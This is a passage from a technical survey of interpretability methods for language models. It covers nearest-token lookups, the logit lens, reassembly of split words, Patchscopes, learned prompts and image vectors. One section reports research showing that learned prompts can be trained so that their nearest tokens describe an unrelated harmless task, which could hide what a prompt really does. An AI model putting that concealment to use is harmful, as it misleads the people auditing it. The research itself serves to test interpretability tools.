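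There is some evidence that models reconstruct information about the input token after partly losing it. In *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer*, Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2019) trained the same architecture on translation, next-word prediction and BERT's fill-in-the-blank task. They grouped the hidden states of the 1,000 most frequent tokens into 10,000 clusters and estimated how much information a cluster carries about the input token. With next-word prediction, this information decreased from layer to layer. With the fill-in-the-blank task, it decreased at first and then recovered in the top two layers. Voita and colleagues suggest that the model recovers it from context.

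Direct lookup in BERT-base shows no such recovery. The two results come from different models and different measures. Lookup succeeds only if the hidden state points towards the correct input vector, but a cluster can be informative wherever it lies. BERT also applies one more trained transformation between its last layer and the comparison with the vocabulary, so its last hidden state can contain the information needed to predict a token without lying near that token's input vector.

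### Searching the whole vocabulary

Conti and colleagues, who did search the full vocabulary, followed "ashamed" through all twelve layers of their fine-tuned BERT. These are its five nearest tokens at selected layers:

| Layer | Nearest tokens, in order |
|---|---|
| Embedding row | ashamed, embarrassed, proud, shame, afraid |
| 1 | ashamed, embarrassed, shame, proud, afraid |
| 3 to 5 | ashamed, embarrassed, shame, sorry, proud |
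| 7 | ashamed, embarrassed, shame, bad, sorry |
| 8 | ashamed, shame, embarrassed, (separator), bad |
| 9 | ashamed, (separator), shame, embarrassed, bad |
| 10 | (separator), ashamed, shame, poor, embarrassed |
| 11 | (separator), (start marker), later, is, and |
| 12 | (separator), 2005, courses, 1985, productive |

The first row compares the embedding of "ashamed" with the other embeddings in the vocabulary before any layer has acted on it. The row includes "proud", which is closer to an opposite than a synonym. The list changes slowly up to layer 7. "Proud" drops out and "bad" comes in, perhaps because the reviewer disliked the film. The separator, a marker placed at the end of each input sentence for BERT, enters in fourth place at layer 8 and moves up one or two places per layer. Between layers 10 and 11, all the words related to shame disappear from the top five.

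At the last layer, the readout fails for almost the whole review. The nearest token is "scenery" at about half of the positions, most of them in one unbroken run, although the review never mentions scenery. At many of the other positions, it is a marker or a word such as "planned" or "been". Only a few words, including "someone", "please" and "money", are still the nearest tokens at their own positions.

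Conti and colleagues conclude that hidden states from layer 8 on become less identifiable and "thus cannot be interpreted in terms of the embedding". Their example, the word "ashamed" in a review, doesn't support such an early cutoff. The word still ranks first at layers 8 and 9 and second at layer 10, where two related words are also in the top five. The readout breaks down at layer 11. Other words in the review may have become unreadable earlier, but the layer-by-layer lists cover only "ashamed".

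The two displays are also inconsistent after layer 12. In the list for "ashamed", the nearest token at that point is the separator, but the output for the whole review has no separator near that word's position. Conti and colleagues don't comment on this, so the exact entries at the last layer deserve some caution.

In their larger experiment, on 500 reviews, Conti and colleagues replaced single tokens with close alternatives and measured how far the hidden states moved. The states moved further at deeper layers, except the last. This shows that small changes to the input grow as they pass through the model, but the experiment did not measure how often a hidden state stays closest to its own input token. The only evidence on that is one word followed through all the layers and one review decoded at the last layer. These examples show that a readable list of nearest tokens can become unreadable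 within a single layer, but they are not enough to set a general cutoff. Conti and colleagues acknowledge that their results cover only one BERT-based model trained for one task.

They attribute the odd behaviour of the last layers to fine-tuning, since a model that only has to output "positive" or "negative" needs little information about each word's identity at the end. This may explain part of it, but Brunner and colleagues also fine-tuned BERT on two other classification tasks and checked how well hidden states could be matched across the last layer. Matching by Euclidean distance became much worse, while matching by cosine similarity changed only slightly.

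The "prepare" example, in which three special tokens led the list at layer 12, comes from the original BERT-base, so special tokens can become the nearest neighbours even without fine-tuning. *Enhancing Continual Learning with Global Prototypes* (Bai, Shang and colleagues, 2022) also lists the neighbours after layer 6, where "prepare" is already second, behind the marker that opens every BERT input. By layer 12 it has dropped to tenth, and even "ignition" is nearer.

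In both examples, a special token displaces the word from first place before any ordinary word does, probably because of the geometry of the vectors rather than the meaning of the sentence. Removing the special tokens would put "prepare" first at layer 6 and "ashamed" first at layer 10. At the last layer, however, "prepare" would rank only seventh and "ashamed" would still be missing from the tokens listed. The two tables may not be strictly comparable, because Bai and colleagues don't name the measure they used for theirs and use the dot product elsewhere in the paper.

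### More recent measurements

The closest recent counterpart uses trained classifiers instead of a nearest-row lookup. Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, examined 25 models, three of which are encoders. For each layer they trained a linear classifier to predict a word's base form, such as "walk" for "walked", from its hidden state. These are the accuracies on English text:

| Relative depth | BERT-base | BERT-large | DeBERTa-v3-large |
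|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 85.8% | 89.6% | 91.4% |
| 25% | 77.3% | 82.0% | 80.5% |
| 50% | 66.5% | 73.7% | 67.3% |
| 75% | 56.4% | 58.5% | 48.2% |
| 100% | 50.7% | 53.1% | 30.9% |

The decline occurs in all three encoders and is steepest in DeBERTa-v3-large, the newest (2021). By contrast, a classifier for grammatical features such as tense and number was still right about 95% of the time at the last layer of each encoder.

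The 50.7% for BERT-base is much lower than the 93% that Brunner and colleagues found for the same model's last layer, but the tasks are very different. Brunner and colleagues' map had only a few dozen tokens to choose from, while Li and Subramani's classifier had all the base forms in the dataset. Rare forms, for which the classifier had few training examples, caused most of its errors. Some of the decline may therefore reflect how hard the vectors are to learn from, and not only what they contain.

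Li and Subramani also trained classifiers on arbitrary labels, one drawn at random for each word form, to see how much a classifier could memorize. These classifiers were almost as accurate as those trained on the real labels, scoring about 76% at the start of BERT-base and 41% at the end. Li and Subramani take this as a sign that the early accuracy reflects surface correlations more than linguistic structure. The result is also relevant to token identity, because a classifier can learn an arbitrary label for "walked" only if it can recognize "walked" in the hidden state. The fall from 76% to 41% is therefore evidence that the word becomes harder to identify with depth.

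## From the current word to the next word in text generators

In an encoder such as BERT, a hidden state near the row for "ashamed" most likely represents the word at its own position. A text generator has to turn each token into a prediction of the next one, so the token nearest a hidden state may be the input token, a prediction of the next token, or neither.

The token alone often doesn't show whether a hidden state reflects the current word or predicts the next one. If " Obama" turns up near the hidden state at " Barack", it could be an early prediction, or it could be there only because the two names have similar rows in the vocabulary matrix.

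Ranks help tell these cases apart. Researchers can run the whole model, note the token with the highest final probability, and then record how that token and the input token rank among all tokens (50,257 in GPT-2) at each layer.

| Rank of the input token | Rank of the final output token | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Near the top | Far down | The model has kept its input |
| Far down | Near the top | The vector already points to the prediction |
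| Near the top | Near the top | Both are present, or the two tokens have similar rows |
| Far down | Far down | The vector represents something else, or the table can't decode it |

The test has two weaknesses. Very common tokens such as commas may rank fairly high for almost any vector, so it helps to compare a token's rank with its rank at other positions. When the model predicts that the current token will repeat, the input and output tokens are the same, so the ranks can't show whether the vector reflects the current token or the prediction.

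### The input that seemed to vanish from GPT-2

The first claim about the shift from the current word to the next was wrong, or at least too strong. In 2020, *interpreting GPT* applied the logit lens to every layer of GPT-2 XL and reported that the input seemed to disappear after a single layer. The top tokens in early layers were sometimes crude guesses at the next word and sometimes nonsense such as "Garland", but almost never the input. The author, nostalgebraist, had expected early layers to look like the input and late layers like the output, with a gradual change in between.

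The main evidence was a plot of the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how badly one probability distribution $Q$ stands in for another distribution $P$:

$$D(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_t P(t) \log \frac{P(t)}{Q(t)}$$

With the model's final distribution as $P$ and each layer's as $Q$, the divergence was very large for the input vector, dropped sharply after the first layer, and then declined smoothly. It looked as if the first layer alone had moved the vector most of the way to the output.

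A commenter called Gurkenglas objected that this divergence is not a distance. It changes if $P$ and $Q$ are swapped, so a large drop doesn't mean that the vector has moved far. Decoded directly, an input vector gives nearly all the probability to its own token, which can make the divergence very large. For a uniform distribution, which contains no information, the divergence is at most the logarithm of 50,257, which is 10.8 with natural logarithms and 15.6 with base 2. The input vector's divergence was well above 30. The first layer could therefore have removed most of the divergence just by making the distribution less extreme.

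Gurkenglas and another commenter, algon33, suggested comparing each layer with the input instead. If $P$ is the input's distribution, the divergence is roughly $-\log Q(x)$, where $x$ is the input token, so it measures how improbable the layer makes that token. nostalgebraist added these plots to the post, along with the input token's rank at each layer. The jump after the first layer remained but was far smaller. The input token often stayed at a rank in the hundreds or thousands. A token at rank 800 is in the top 2% of the vocabulary but would not appear in a list of the five or ten nearest tokens.

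Some tokens kept a much better rank than others. In one test text, a sentence explaining that people sometimes use "plasma" to mean a state of matter is followed by "Other times, when people say". GPT-2 correctly predicts "plasma" as the next word, but the word reaches the top rank only in the last layers. The added plots show that the first "plasma" keeps an unusually good rank at its own position, where later positions can retrieve it through attention. This resolves an earlier puzzle, which was that the model seemed to have discarded a word it later had to copy.

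nostalgebraist guessed that early layers preserve rare or surprising tokens for this purpose, but noted that "G" and "PT", the pieces of "GPT", were not well preserved in another passage even at their first appearance. Three commas in that passage also had very different rank curves, so context matters as well as the token itself. These are observations on a few short texts, and they support only the modest conclusion that GPT-2 often keeps some trace of its input below the top of the list.

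### Where newer models switch

In a newer model, the input token stays near the top of the list for much longer. In *Residual Connections and the Causal Shift*, Lys, Gripon and colleagues (2026) used the logit lens to decode the hidden states of Gemma-2-2B, a 26-layer Google model with tied weights, on 1,000 sequences of Wikipedia text. At each layer, they counted how often the top five tokens included the input token and how often they included the next token in the text. Input matches were more common until around layer 17, about two thirds of the way through the model, when next-token matches overtook them.

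Their worked example comes from an article on the Fourier transform, which contains the words "musical chord into the intensities of its". These are the decoded tokens at four of the positions:

| Layers | At "musical" | At "chord" | At "into" | At "of" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 6 | musical | chord | into, (start marker) | of, (start marker) |
| 7 to 9 | musical | chord | AnchorStyles, These | lenker |
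| 10 | musical | chords | itself | ReusableCell |
| 13 | musical | itself | lenker | lenker |
| 14 to 17 | musical | itself | Thefe, lenker | lenker, various |
| 18 to 20 | musical | into | individual, separate | various |
| 21 to 26 | instrument | into | its | various, its, the |

The switch happens at different depths for different words. At "chord", the nearest token changes from the current word to "itself" at around layer 11, then to the correct next word at layer 18. At "musical", the current word remains the nearest token through layer 20. It is then replaced by "instrument", a sensible guess, although the article continues with "chord". Someone who looked only for the next word of the text could conclude that this vector never became a prediction, so it's better to track the model's final prediction.

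Some middle-layer tokens are plausible continuations of the text, although Lys and colleagues describe these layers as having no meaningful correspondence to it. At "into", for example, the tokens include "individual" and "separate", and one can split a chord into individual notes. These tokens match neither the input nor the final output, so the two ranks would miss them, and a list can be useful even when the input and output tokens both rank low. Other tokens do look unrelated to the text. "AnchorStyles" and "ReusableCell" are names from program code, and "Thefe" is probably "These" from an old book, with the long s read as an f by scanning software.

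Lys and colleagues also measured how far a hidden state has moved along the line from the input token's row to the next token's row. Such a measure can be written as

$$\pi = \frac{(h - e_{\text{in}}) \cdot (e_{\text{out}} - e_{\text{in}})}{\lVert e_{\text{out}} - e_{\text{in}} \rVert^2}$$

The score is 0 at the input row and 1 at the output row. A score of 0.5 can mean that the vector lies halfway between the rows, but a vector at right angles to both also scores 0.5 if the rows are equally long. Distinguishing these cases requires the two cosines, which the paper also reports. The paper finds a similar shift in Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B, though at different depths.

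If the leftover input interferes with the prediction, weakening it should help. Lys and colleagues trained small GPT-2-style models that could learn to shrink the vector carried forward at a layer before adding that layer's output. These models scored 0.3 to 0.8 points higher than the ordinary design on four text collections. The improvement fits their idea, but it is small enough that it should be checked with repeated training runs.

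### One table or two

In a tied model, a single lookup can follow the whole shift from the current word to the next, but each token it returns is hard to interpret because it could reflect either word. In an untied model, a neighbour in $W_E$ is more likely to reflect the current word, and a neighbour in $W_U$ the next one. However, a hidden state close to the output may not resemble any particular row of $W_E$. In the untied OLMo model described earlier, a token's vectors in $W_E$ and $W_U$ are almost at right angles, so a state that is clearly closest to " sat" in $W_U$ could be no nearer to " sat" in $W_E$ than to thousands of other rows.

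This also complicates the result for Mistral-7B, which has two tables. Lys and colleagues don't specify which table the next token's vector came from, and the cosine could be quite different with the other.

Lopardo and colleagues found that a shared table resembles an output table more than an input table. They compared tied and untied versions of OLMo with 1 billion parameters. Separately trained models need not use the same coordinates, so they first fitted a linear map from one table to the other, then averaged the cosine between the two vectors for each token. The shared table had an average cosine of 0.72 with the untied output table and 0.53 with the untied input table. When the map was restricted to rotations, the figures were 0.67 and 0.42. A comparison of GPT-Neo-2.7B, which is tied, with Pythia-2.8B, which isn't, gave 0.64 for the output table and 0.51 for the input table.

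Their explanation is that the output step is closer to the training error, so it applies a stronger correction to the table. When they trained a tied OLMo from scratch, the output side supplied about 70% of the total gradient, measured by length, over the first 1,000 steps. In the untied model, where the two tables are trained separately, the output table had moved much further from its random starting values after 20,000 steps than the input table had (cosine with the start of 0.56, compared with 0.87).

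They then tried to show the cause directly by multiplying the input-side gradient by five. After 10,000 steps, similarity to the untied input table rose from 0.216 to 0.222, and similarity to the output table fell from 0.384 to 0.369. Both changes are in the expected direction but tiny. A map fitted between two random tables of this size would produce a cosine of about 0.2, so the first pair of figures is hardly above chance. The comparison of finished models is stronger evidence, although it rests on one training run per setting, and the two OLMo versions also differ in their training data.

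The neighbours that the readout finds in a tied table therefore probably reflect which words the model treats as interchangeable continuations more than which words it treats alike as inputs, though the two often coincide. After 10,000 training steps, the rows of the untied input table all had similar lengths, between roughly 0.8 and 1.0. In the tied table and the untied output table, a row's length depended on how common the token was, so the choice between cosine similarity and the dot product should matter more there.

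Tying may also affect the early layers themselves. Lopardo and colleagues trained a tuned lens on both OLMo versions. At the input layer, the lens's predictions were 9.2 bits from the model's final predictions in the tied version, compared with 7.0 bits in the untied one. They caution that later layers may make up for this.

### Putting a split word back together

Splitting a word artificially helps distinguish a hidden state that represents the current word from one that predicts the next. In *From Tokens to Words*, Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) split single-token words, such as "cats", into pieces, such as "ca" and "ts", and fed the pieces to the model. If the hidden state at "ts" is closest to the row for "cats", the model can't simply be retaining its input token, because it never received the token "cats". The match is also unlikely to be a prediction, because "cats" rarely follows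 "cats". The most natural explanation is that the model has assembled the word from its pieces.

They took words longer than three characters from Wikipedia text, split each at random into two to five pieces, and included the preceding 100 tokens as context. Their main model was Llama2-7B, which has 32 layers and separate input and output tables. They call their method the logit lens, but they look up the hidden state in the input table $W_E$ because they want the current word. At each layer they counted how often the original word ranked first in the whole vocabulary.

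The rate at which the original word came first started to rise after layer 4 and was high from layer 8. It peaked at more than 80% around layer 15 and then declined, possibly because the vector turns towards the next word. The original came first in at least one layer for 93.2% of the words, a higher figure than the peak because it counts a success at any layer. Without the context, the rates were only slightly lower, so the model isn't simply inferring the word from the sentence. Llama3-8B, Mistral-7B and Yi-6B showed the same pattern.

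Typing errors are a harder test because the pieces no longer spell the word. Kaplan and colleagues swapped, deleted or inserted a character in each word. For example, "development" might become "develpoment", which the tokenizer splits into "de", "vel", "p" and "oment". The correctly spelled word ranked first for about 40% of the damaged words at the best layers, again around layer 15. It ranked first in at least one layer for 66% of them.

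These lookups used the dot product, so an appendix repeats the experiment with cosine similarity, on words split before a suffix, such as "eat" and "ing". The two curves are nearly identical, and both peak in the middle layers. Similar row lengths in Llama2's input table would explain this, and the rows did have similar lengths in the untied OLMo. The two measures might not agree in a tied model.

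The model first has to combine a word's pieces at one position. Kaplan and colleagues examined 5,571 two-piece words and found that the final piece attended to the piece before it much more than a one-token word attended to the token before it, but only in layers 1 and 2. From layer 3 to layer 17, the final piece attended less to the piece before it than a one-token word did to the token before it.

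The weights of GPT-2 contain a similar pattern, which one can find without running the model on any text. Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, isolated the part of the first layer's attention score that depends only on the two tokens:

$$T_{i,j} = \frac{e_i \, W^{QK} e_j^{\top}}{\sigma_i \, \sigma_j}$$

Here $e_i$ is the row of the current token, $e_j$ is that of an earlier one, $W^{QK}$ combines an attention head's query and key weights, and the two $\sigma$ come from layer normalization. For the current token "iens", the earlier token with the highest score in two of the twelve heads is " sap", which completes " sapiens". In one of these heads, the three highest-scoring earlier tokens for " Jackson" are " Peter", " Jesse" and " Michael". This head's scores separated frequent token pairs from others with an average accuracy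 measure of 0.88 across all current tokens, where 0.5 is chance. Other terms in the score raise it for nearby positions. GPT-2 can therefore gather the pieces of a word in its first layer, but the weights of one layer aren't enough to determine whether it then represents the whole word.

Kaplan and colleagues trace that step to the feed-forward parts of the model. In the typing-error experiment, the output of these parts matched the correct word's row in at least one layer for about 70% of the words, and it did so a few layers before the hidden state did. When they set the matching outputs to zero, which affected about 5% of the layers, the share of split words they could recover fell from 85% to 18%. Zeroing the same number of random outputs changed almost nothing.

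This drop is unsurprising, because they had chosen these outputs for pointing towards the word's row, and removing them was bound to move the hidden state away from it. A second test avoids this problem by measuring what the model writes. When asked for the capital of a country whose name was split into two tokens, Llama2-7B was right 88% of the time. Its accuracy fell to 74% when random outputs were removed, and to 41% when the outputs that pointed towards the country's row were removed. Those outputs therefore contributed to the answer.

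### Words that have no row of their own

Llama2's vocabulary has no entry for "unhappiness". The tokenizer splits the word into "un", "h" and "appiness", and $W_E$ has a row for each piece but none for the whole word. If the model forms a vector for the whole word, the readout has no token for it and may list "sad" or one of the pieces instead.

There is evidence that such vectors exist. Kaplan and colleagues collected 10,000 real words of two to four tokens and shuffled their tokens to make nonwords, keeping prefixes at the front and suffixes at the end. A classifier labelled the hidden state at the last token as word or nonword, based on its four nearest neighbours among the other words and nonwords. Its accuracy peaked at 89%, at layer 13. At the second-to-last token, where the word is still incomplete, it reached only 61%. The hidden state evidently indicates that a real word has ended,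 but this result doesn't show whether it also identifies the word.

To find out which word it is, one can hand the vector back to the model. Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024), in *Patchscopes*, developed a general version of this idea:

1. Run the model on the original text and save a hidden state.
2. Run it on a second text that contains a placeholder.
3. Overwrite the placeholder's hidden state at some layer with the saved one.
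4. Let the model finish, and take what it writes as the description.

The second text determines the kind of description the model produces. For example, it may prompt the model for a repetition or begin a list of names with their definitions. The logit lens is a special case in which one inserts the vector at the last layer, so only the output step remains.

Kaplan and colleagues gave Llama2-7B the prompt "Repeat this word twice: 1) X 2)" and replaced X with the hidden state of a word's last piece. When the hidden state came from layers 5 to 7, the model wrote out the whole word correctly 64% of the time. It succeeded on 77.4% of the words using the hidden state from at least one layer.

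They conclude that the model has an inner vocabulary that is larger than the tokenizer's but lacks some of these words. When the model fails the test on a word, that is weak evidence that the word is missing from the inner vocabulary, since the prompt may not have worked for that vector. When it succeeds, the vector might still hold the word's pieces separately, and the model might copy them out without treating them as one word. They don't report the same test on invented words, which would help separate the two explanations for a success, because a model that only copies pieces should also repeat nonsense.

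The best layers come much earlier here than in the lookup for split words, where they were around layer 15. The two tests used different words, but the difference in method probably matters too. A lookup works only if the vector is already nearest to the right row. A transplanted vector passes through more layers, which can complete an unfinished representation. Ghandeharioun and colleagues note that the description shows what the model can derive from the vector, which may be more than the vector contained.

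Their example of "Diana, Princess of Wales" shows the benefit. They took the hidden state at "Wales" from successive layers of Vicuna 13B, a chat model based on Llama, and inserted it into a list of names and descriptions. With the state from layers 1 and 2, the model described a country in the United Kingdom; with layer 3, a country in Europe; with layer 4, a title held by female sovereigns or queens consort; and with layer 5, the title of the Prince of Wales's wife. It did not describe Diana herself, with her dates, until layer 6. No vocabulary token stands for her, so a list of nearest tokens could at best have hinted at this sequence with several words.

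The method can also find predictions that a direct lookup misses. Ghandeharioun and colleagues inserted hidden states into a prompt made of repeated tokens and checked whether the model produced the same next token as it had for the original text. In four models with 6 to 13 billion parameters, this worked better than the logit lens and the tuned lens from layer 10 onwards. In the first ten layers, it was no better than the logit lens. Some hidden states whose nearest tokens look like nonsense may therefore already contain the prediction, in a form that only the model's later layers can use.

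The result depends on which layer the vector is taken from and which layer it is inserted into. Hussein, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Explain Their Internal Mechanisms?*, advise starting with the same layer for both, and using an earlier target layer for longer descriptions. Late target layers tend to work less well, probably because the model has by then shifted to predicting the next token. The layers below a late insertion have also already processed the placeholder "x", and later positions can still attend to those earlier traces of it while the model writes.

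A fluent answer can also come mostly from the model that reads the vector, with little information from the vector. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) argues that common tests of such methods fail to distinguish between these two sources. On one of its datasets, PersonaQA-Fantasy, Patchscopes scored almost zero, and the only answer marked correct was an accidental match inside a longer word. Repeating a word is more constrained than answering a question about a person, but the model could still use its knowledge of spelling to fill in what the vector lacks.

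### Adding the missing rows

If a hidden state stands for a whole word, the model should be able to use it as one. Kaplan and colleagues tested this by adding new entries to Llama2-7B's vocabulary. For each word that the model could repeat, they took the hidden state from the earliest layer at which it could do so. They rotated this state into the coordinates of $W_E$ to get an input row and into those of $W_U$ to get an output row. They found the rotations using only existing tokens, whose hidden states and rows are both known. They then trained one correction matrix for $W_E$ and one for $W_U$ on 20 million tokens of text, leaving the rest of the model unchanged.

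For comparison, they built rows in a simpler way, by averaging the rows of the word's pieces. The results on three collections of text were:

| | Wikipedia (English) | Biomedical abstracts | Wikipedia (Arabic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words tried | 14,100 | 9,500 | 4,400 |
| Words added | 10,100 | 5,400 | 700 |
| New words predicted as one token, averaged rows | 7.1% | 12.3% | 11.7% |
| New words predicted as one token, rows from hidden states | 17.1% | 18.0% | 40.2% |
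| Accuracy on all tokens, original model | 52.2% | 51.7% | 53.5% |
| Accuracy on all tokens, averaged rows | 47.3% | 47.9% | 21.1% |
| Accuracy on all tokens, rows from hidden states | 51.9% | 51.1% | 53.2% |
| Reduction in text length, in tokens | 10.5% | 13.5% | 14.5% |

The averaged rows damaged the model, especially in Arabic, while the rows from hidden states left its accuracy almost intact. This suggests that the hidden states are more than a mixture of the pieces, since otherwise the two kinds of row should have worked about equally well. With the rows from hidden states, overall accuracy fell by 0.3 to 0.6 points in all three collections, although Kaplan and colleagues write in their introduction that performance improves slightly.

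The model also doesn't use the new English entries as readily as its old ones. When a new word came next, the original model predicted the word's first piece correctly 32.2% of the time. The extended model was correct 28.4% of the time, even though either the first piece or the new token counted as correct. The test covers only words that had already passed the repetition test. About one in six Arabic words passed, which Kaplan and colleagues take as a sign that Llama2-7B has no whole-word representation for many Arabic words.

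## Reading vectors that never were tokens: learned prompts, images and speech

The split-word experiments had a correct answer because the researchers knew which word they had split. But many models also accept vectors that don't come from the text part of the embedding matrix. Some are learned directly in training, and others come from a separate network that processes images or sound. The readout lists the nearest tokens for these vectors too, but a learned vector or an image patch has no input token to compare the list with. One can only judge whether the list is a good description, and even a list that fits may have little to do with how the model uses the vector.

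### Learned prompts

People usually steer a language model by writing an instruction in front of the text. Prompt tuning replaces the written instruction with vectors that a training procedure finds. Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021), in *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, applied it to T5, a family of encoder-decoder models from Google. They put a series of vectors $P$ in front of the embeddings of the input text $X$ and adjusted them to make the correct output $Y$ more probable:

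$$\max_{P} \; \log p\left(Y \mid [P; X]\right)$$

The model's own weights stay fixed. In the largest T5, which has 11 billion parameters, a prompt of five vectors has only 20,480 numbers to train. The experiments usually used prompts of 100 vectors. With the largest model, these prompts did as well on a set of eight language tasks as retraining the whole model.

Training can move these vectors anywhere, so they need not stay near a row of $W_E$. Lester and colleagues looked up the five nearest tokens to each vector by cosine similarity and found tight groups of related words. One group contained "Technology", "technology", "Technologies", "technological" and "technologies", and another contained "entirely", "completely", "totally", "altogether" and "100%". Random vectors from the same space had no such groups near them, which they took as a sign that the prompts learn something word-like.

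The vectors' starting points may explain part of this. By default, some vectors began as embeddings of the task's answer labels and the rest as embeddings of common tokens. A vector that starts at the embedding of "technology" and moves only a little will still have "technologies" as a neighbour. Similarly, vectors that started at labels often still had those labels among their neighbours after training. Labels also turned up near vectors that had started at random values, which is more informative because training must have moved those vectors towards the labels.

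The nearest tokens did not form an instruction when read in order, and in long prompts several vectors often shared the same nearest token. The clearest hint of content came from prompts for BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, about a fifth of which concern nature or science. Words such as "science" and "engineering" were often among the nearest tokens, which suggests that the prompt may prepare the model for a subject area. Lester and colleagues give examples but no counts, so it is hard to say how typical such lists are.

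### Prompts whose neighbours describe another task

A prompt can do one job while its nearest tokens describe another. Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Prompt Waywardness*, showed this by choosing an unrelated target text and training a prompt to stay close to it while solving a task. They minimized

$$\mathcal{L}(P) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}(P) + \gamma \, \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \lVert p_i - e_{t_i} \rVert^2$$

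where $p_i$ is the $i$-th prompt vector, $e_{t_i}$ is the embedding of the $i$-th token of the target text, and $n$ is the number of tokens. With $\gamma = 0$ this is ordinary prompt tuning. Most of the experiments used 0.01. Training always started from the target text's own embeddings, with or without the penalty.

The model was GPT-2 Large, with 774 million parameters. The researchers used five classification tasks and 62 target texts, 32 of them instructions for other tasks and 30 of them random sentences from a large text collection. They repeated each run with three random seeds. The last column of the table gives the word overlap between the nearest tokens and the target text, ignoring punctuation, articles and inflection.

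| Task | Accuracy, ordinary prompt | Accuracy, prompt near unrelated text | Overlap with that text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, two classes | 92.4% | 91.9% | 98.1% |
| Film reviews, five classes | 50.3% | 49.3% | 94.2% |
| News topics | 88.1% | 87.3% | 97.4% |
| Subjective or objective sentences | 90.5% | 89.2% | 95.9% |
| Type of answer a question needs | 88.0% | 86.0% | 86.1% |

One learned prompt sorted news articles by topic with 89.2% accuracy, although its nearest tokens were an instruction to draw a conclusion from two facts. Another rated film reviews, although its nearest tokens formed a line of C++ code that keeps a number within a range. Prompts held near a correct description of their task lost 1.6% of their accuracy on average, compared with 1.4% for prompts held near unrelated text.

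The mismatch was easier to produce in larger models. On two-class film reviews, the loss was 1.2% with the smallest GPT-2 and 0.2% with GPT-2 XL. Very short prompts made the mismatch harder to produce, and the overlap fell below 60% when the target texts were four tokens long.

Khashabi and colleagues explain the result in two steps. Each token is the nearest one to infinitely many vectors, so the readout can't tell those vectors apart. The model receives the exact vector, and its many layers can turn small differences between vectors with the same nearest token into different outputs. The study picked the nearest token by dot product, but the result should also hold for cosine similarity, because the penalty pulls each vector so close to a token's embedding that the two point in nearly the same direction.

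The experiment shows that a readable list of nearest tokens isn't enough to establish what a learned vector does. This doesn't mean that ordinary prompts usually have misleading nearest tokens, because the researchers trained these prompts to have them. But someone could use the same method to hide what a prompt does. Khashabi and colleagues give the example of a developer whose prompt for ranking job applicants discriminates against a minority, while its nearest tokens describe a harmless task.

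When the nearest tokens differed from the target text, the mismatched word sometimes hinted at the prompt's real task. Examples are "terrible" in a prompt for rating films and "Category" in one for sorting news. "GoPro", in another film-rating prompt, is harder to explain.

### How an image enters a language model

A vision-language model accepts pictures as well as text. Its vision encoder divides the picture into patches and computes a vector $v_i$ for each. A small network called the projector then maps these vectors to length $d$, and the model places the results in front of the text embeddings:

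$$\left[\,\mathrm{proj}(v_1), \dots, \mathrm{proj}(v_m), \; e_{t_1}, \dots, e_{t_n}\right]$$

The same layers then process both kinds of vector. Krojer and colleagues built nine models to study what the image vectors contain, pairing each of three language models (OLMo-7B, Llama3-8B and Qwen2-7B) with each of three vision encoders (CLIP, SigLIP and DINOv2). They trained only the projector, on about 96,000 images with detailed captions. This training rewards image vectors that help the fixed language model write the caption, whether or not they lie near a row of $W_E$. DINOv2 was trained without text, so its earlier training did not push its vectors to resemble words.

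The study also covers six existing models: Molmo-7B-D, Molmo-72B, LLaVA-1.5-7B, LLaVA-NeXT-34B, Qwen2-VL-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-32B. For each of the 15 models, the researchers took 100 random image patches and described their vectors at several layers using the nearest-token readout, the logit lens, and LatentLens, which searches among hidden states of words in captions.

OpenAI's GPT-5 judged the descriptions. It received the image, with a red box around the patch and its eight neighbours, and the top five words from one method. It could accept a word as concrete (visible in the box), abstract (related to what is there) or global (present elsewhere in the image). A vector counted as interpretable if GPT-5 accepted at least one of the five words.

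To check the judge, Krojer and colleagues labelled 1,020 cases themselves and agreed with it on 84.4% of them. Since two judges would sometimes agree by luck, they also report Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa was 0.68, which implies a chance agreement of about 51%. The judge is therefore good enough to compare methods that differ widely, but it disagreed with people in roughly one case in six.

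### What the three methods found

On average across all 15 models and the layers tested, the judge found 32% of image vectors interpretable with the nearest-token readout, 24% with the logit lens and 68% with LatentLens.

Nearest-token scores depended heavily on the language model. Among the nine purpose-built models, they were 34 to 62% for OLMo, 20 to 50% for Llama3 and under 20% for Qwen2. With LatentLens, almost all nine models scored between 60 and 85% at every layer, so Qwen2's low nearest-token scores don't mean that its image vectors lack describable content. Each percentage comes from only 100 patches and could be off by up to about ten points, but the gap between the two methods for Qwen2 is much larger.

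The logit lens did poorly in the early layers and much better in the late layers of some models, reaching 60 to 80% in OLMo at layers 24 and 30. It can mislead by returning a plausible next word instead of the word in the image. At one patch in a picture of written text, LatentLens returned "couch", the word shown, while the logit lens returned "potato".

Among the six existing models, LatentLens scored highest on Molmo-7B-D, with 86%, and lowest on the two models with 32 and 34 billion parameters, with 33 to 35%. The nearest-token readout scored unusually high on only one model, Molmo-72B, with 70%. Krojer and colleagues attribute this to an OLMo language model, but the released Molmo-72B is built on Qwen2-72B. So it seems a Qwen2 model can have image vectors close to its vocabulary rows, perhaps because Molmo's developers trained the language model as well as the projector.

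### Image vectors resemble words in context

LatentLens can compare an image vector from one layer with text hidden states from another. When an image vector has just entered the model, its nearest text states usually come from the middle layers, often layer 8 or 16, rather than the earliest ones. With Qwen2 and SigLIP, the nearest text states came from layer 16 whatever the layer of the image vector. Krojer and colleagues call this pattern the Mid-Layer Leap and also found it in the six existing models, though in Qwen2-VL-7B the leap went only to layer 4.

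The early layers also change image vectors much less than text vectors. In the nine purpose-built models, the cosine between a text token's hidden state and its starting vector was often below 0.4 by layer 4. For image vectors, this cosine often stayed above 0.8 into the middle layers. A likely reason is that image vectors are often 10 to 100 times as long as text vectors, so whatever a layer adds to them changes their direction less.

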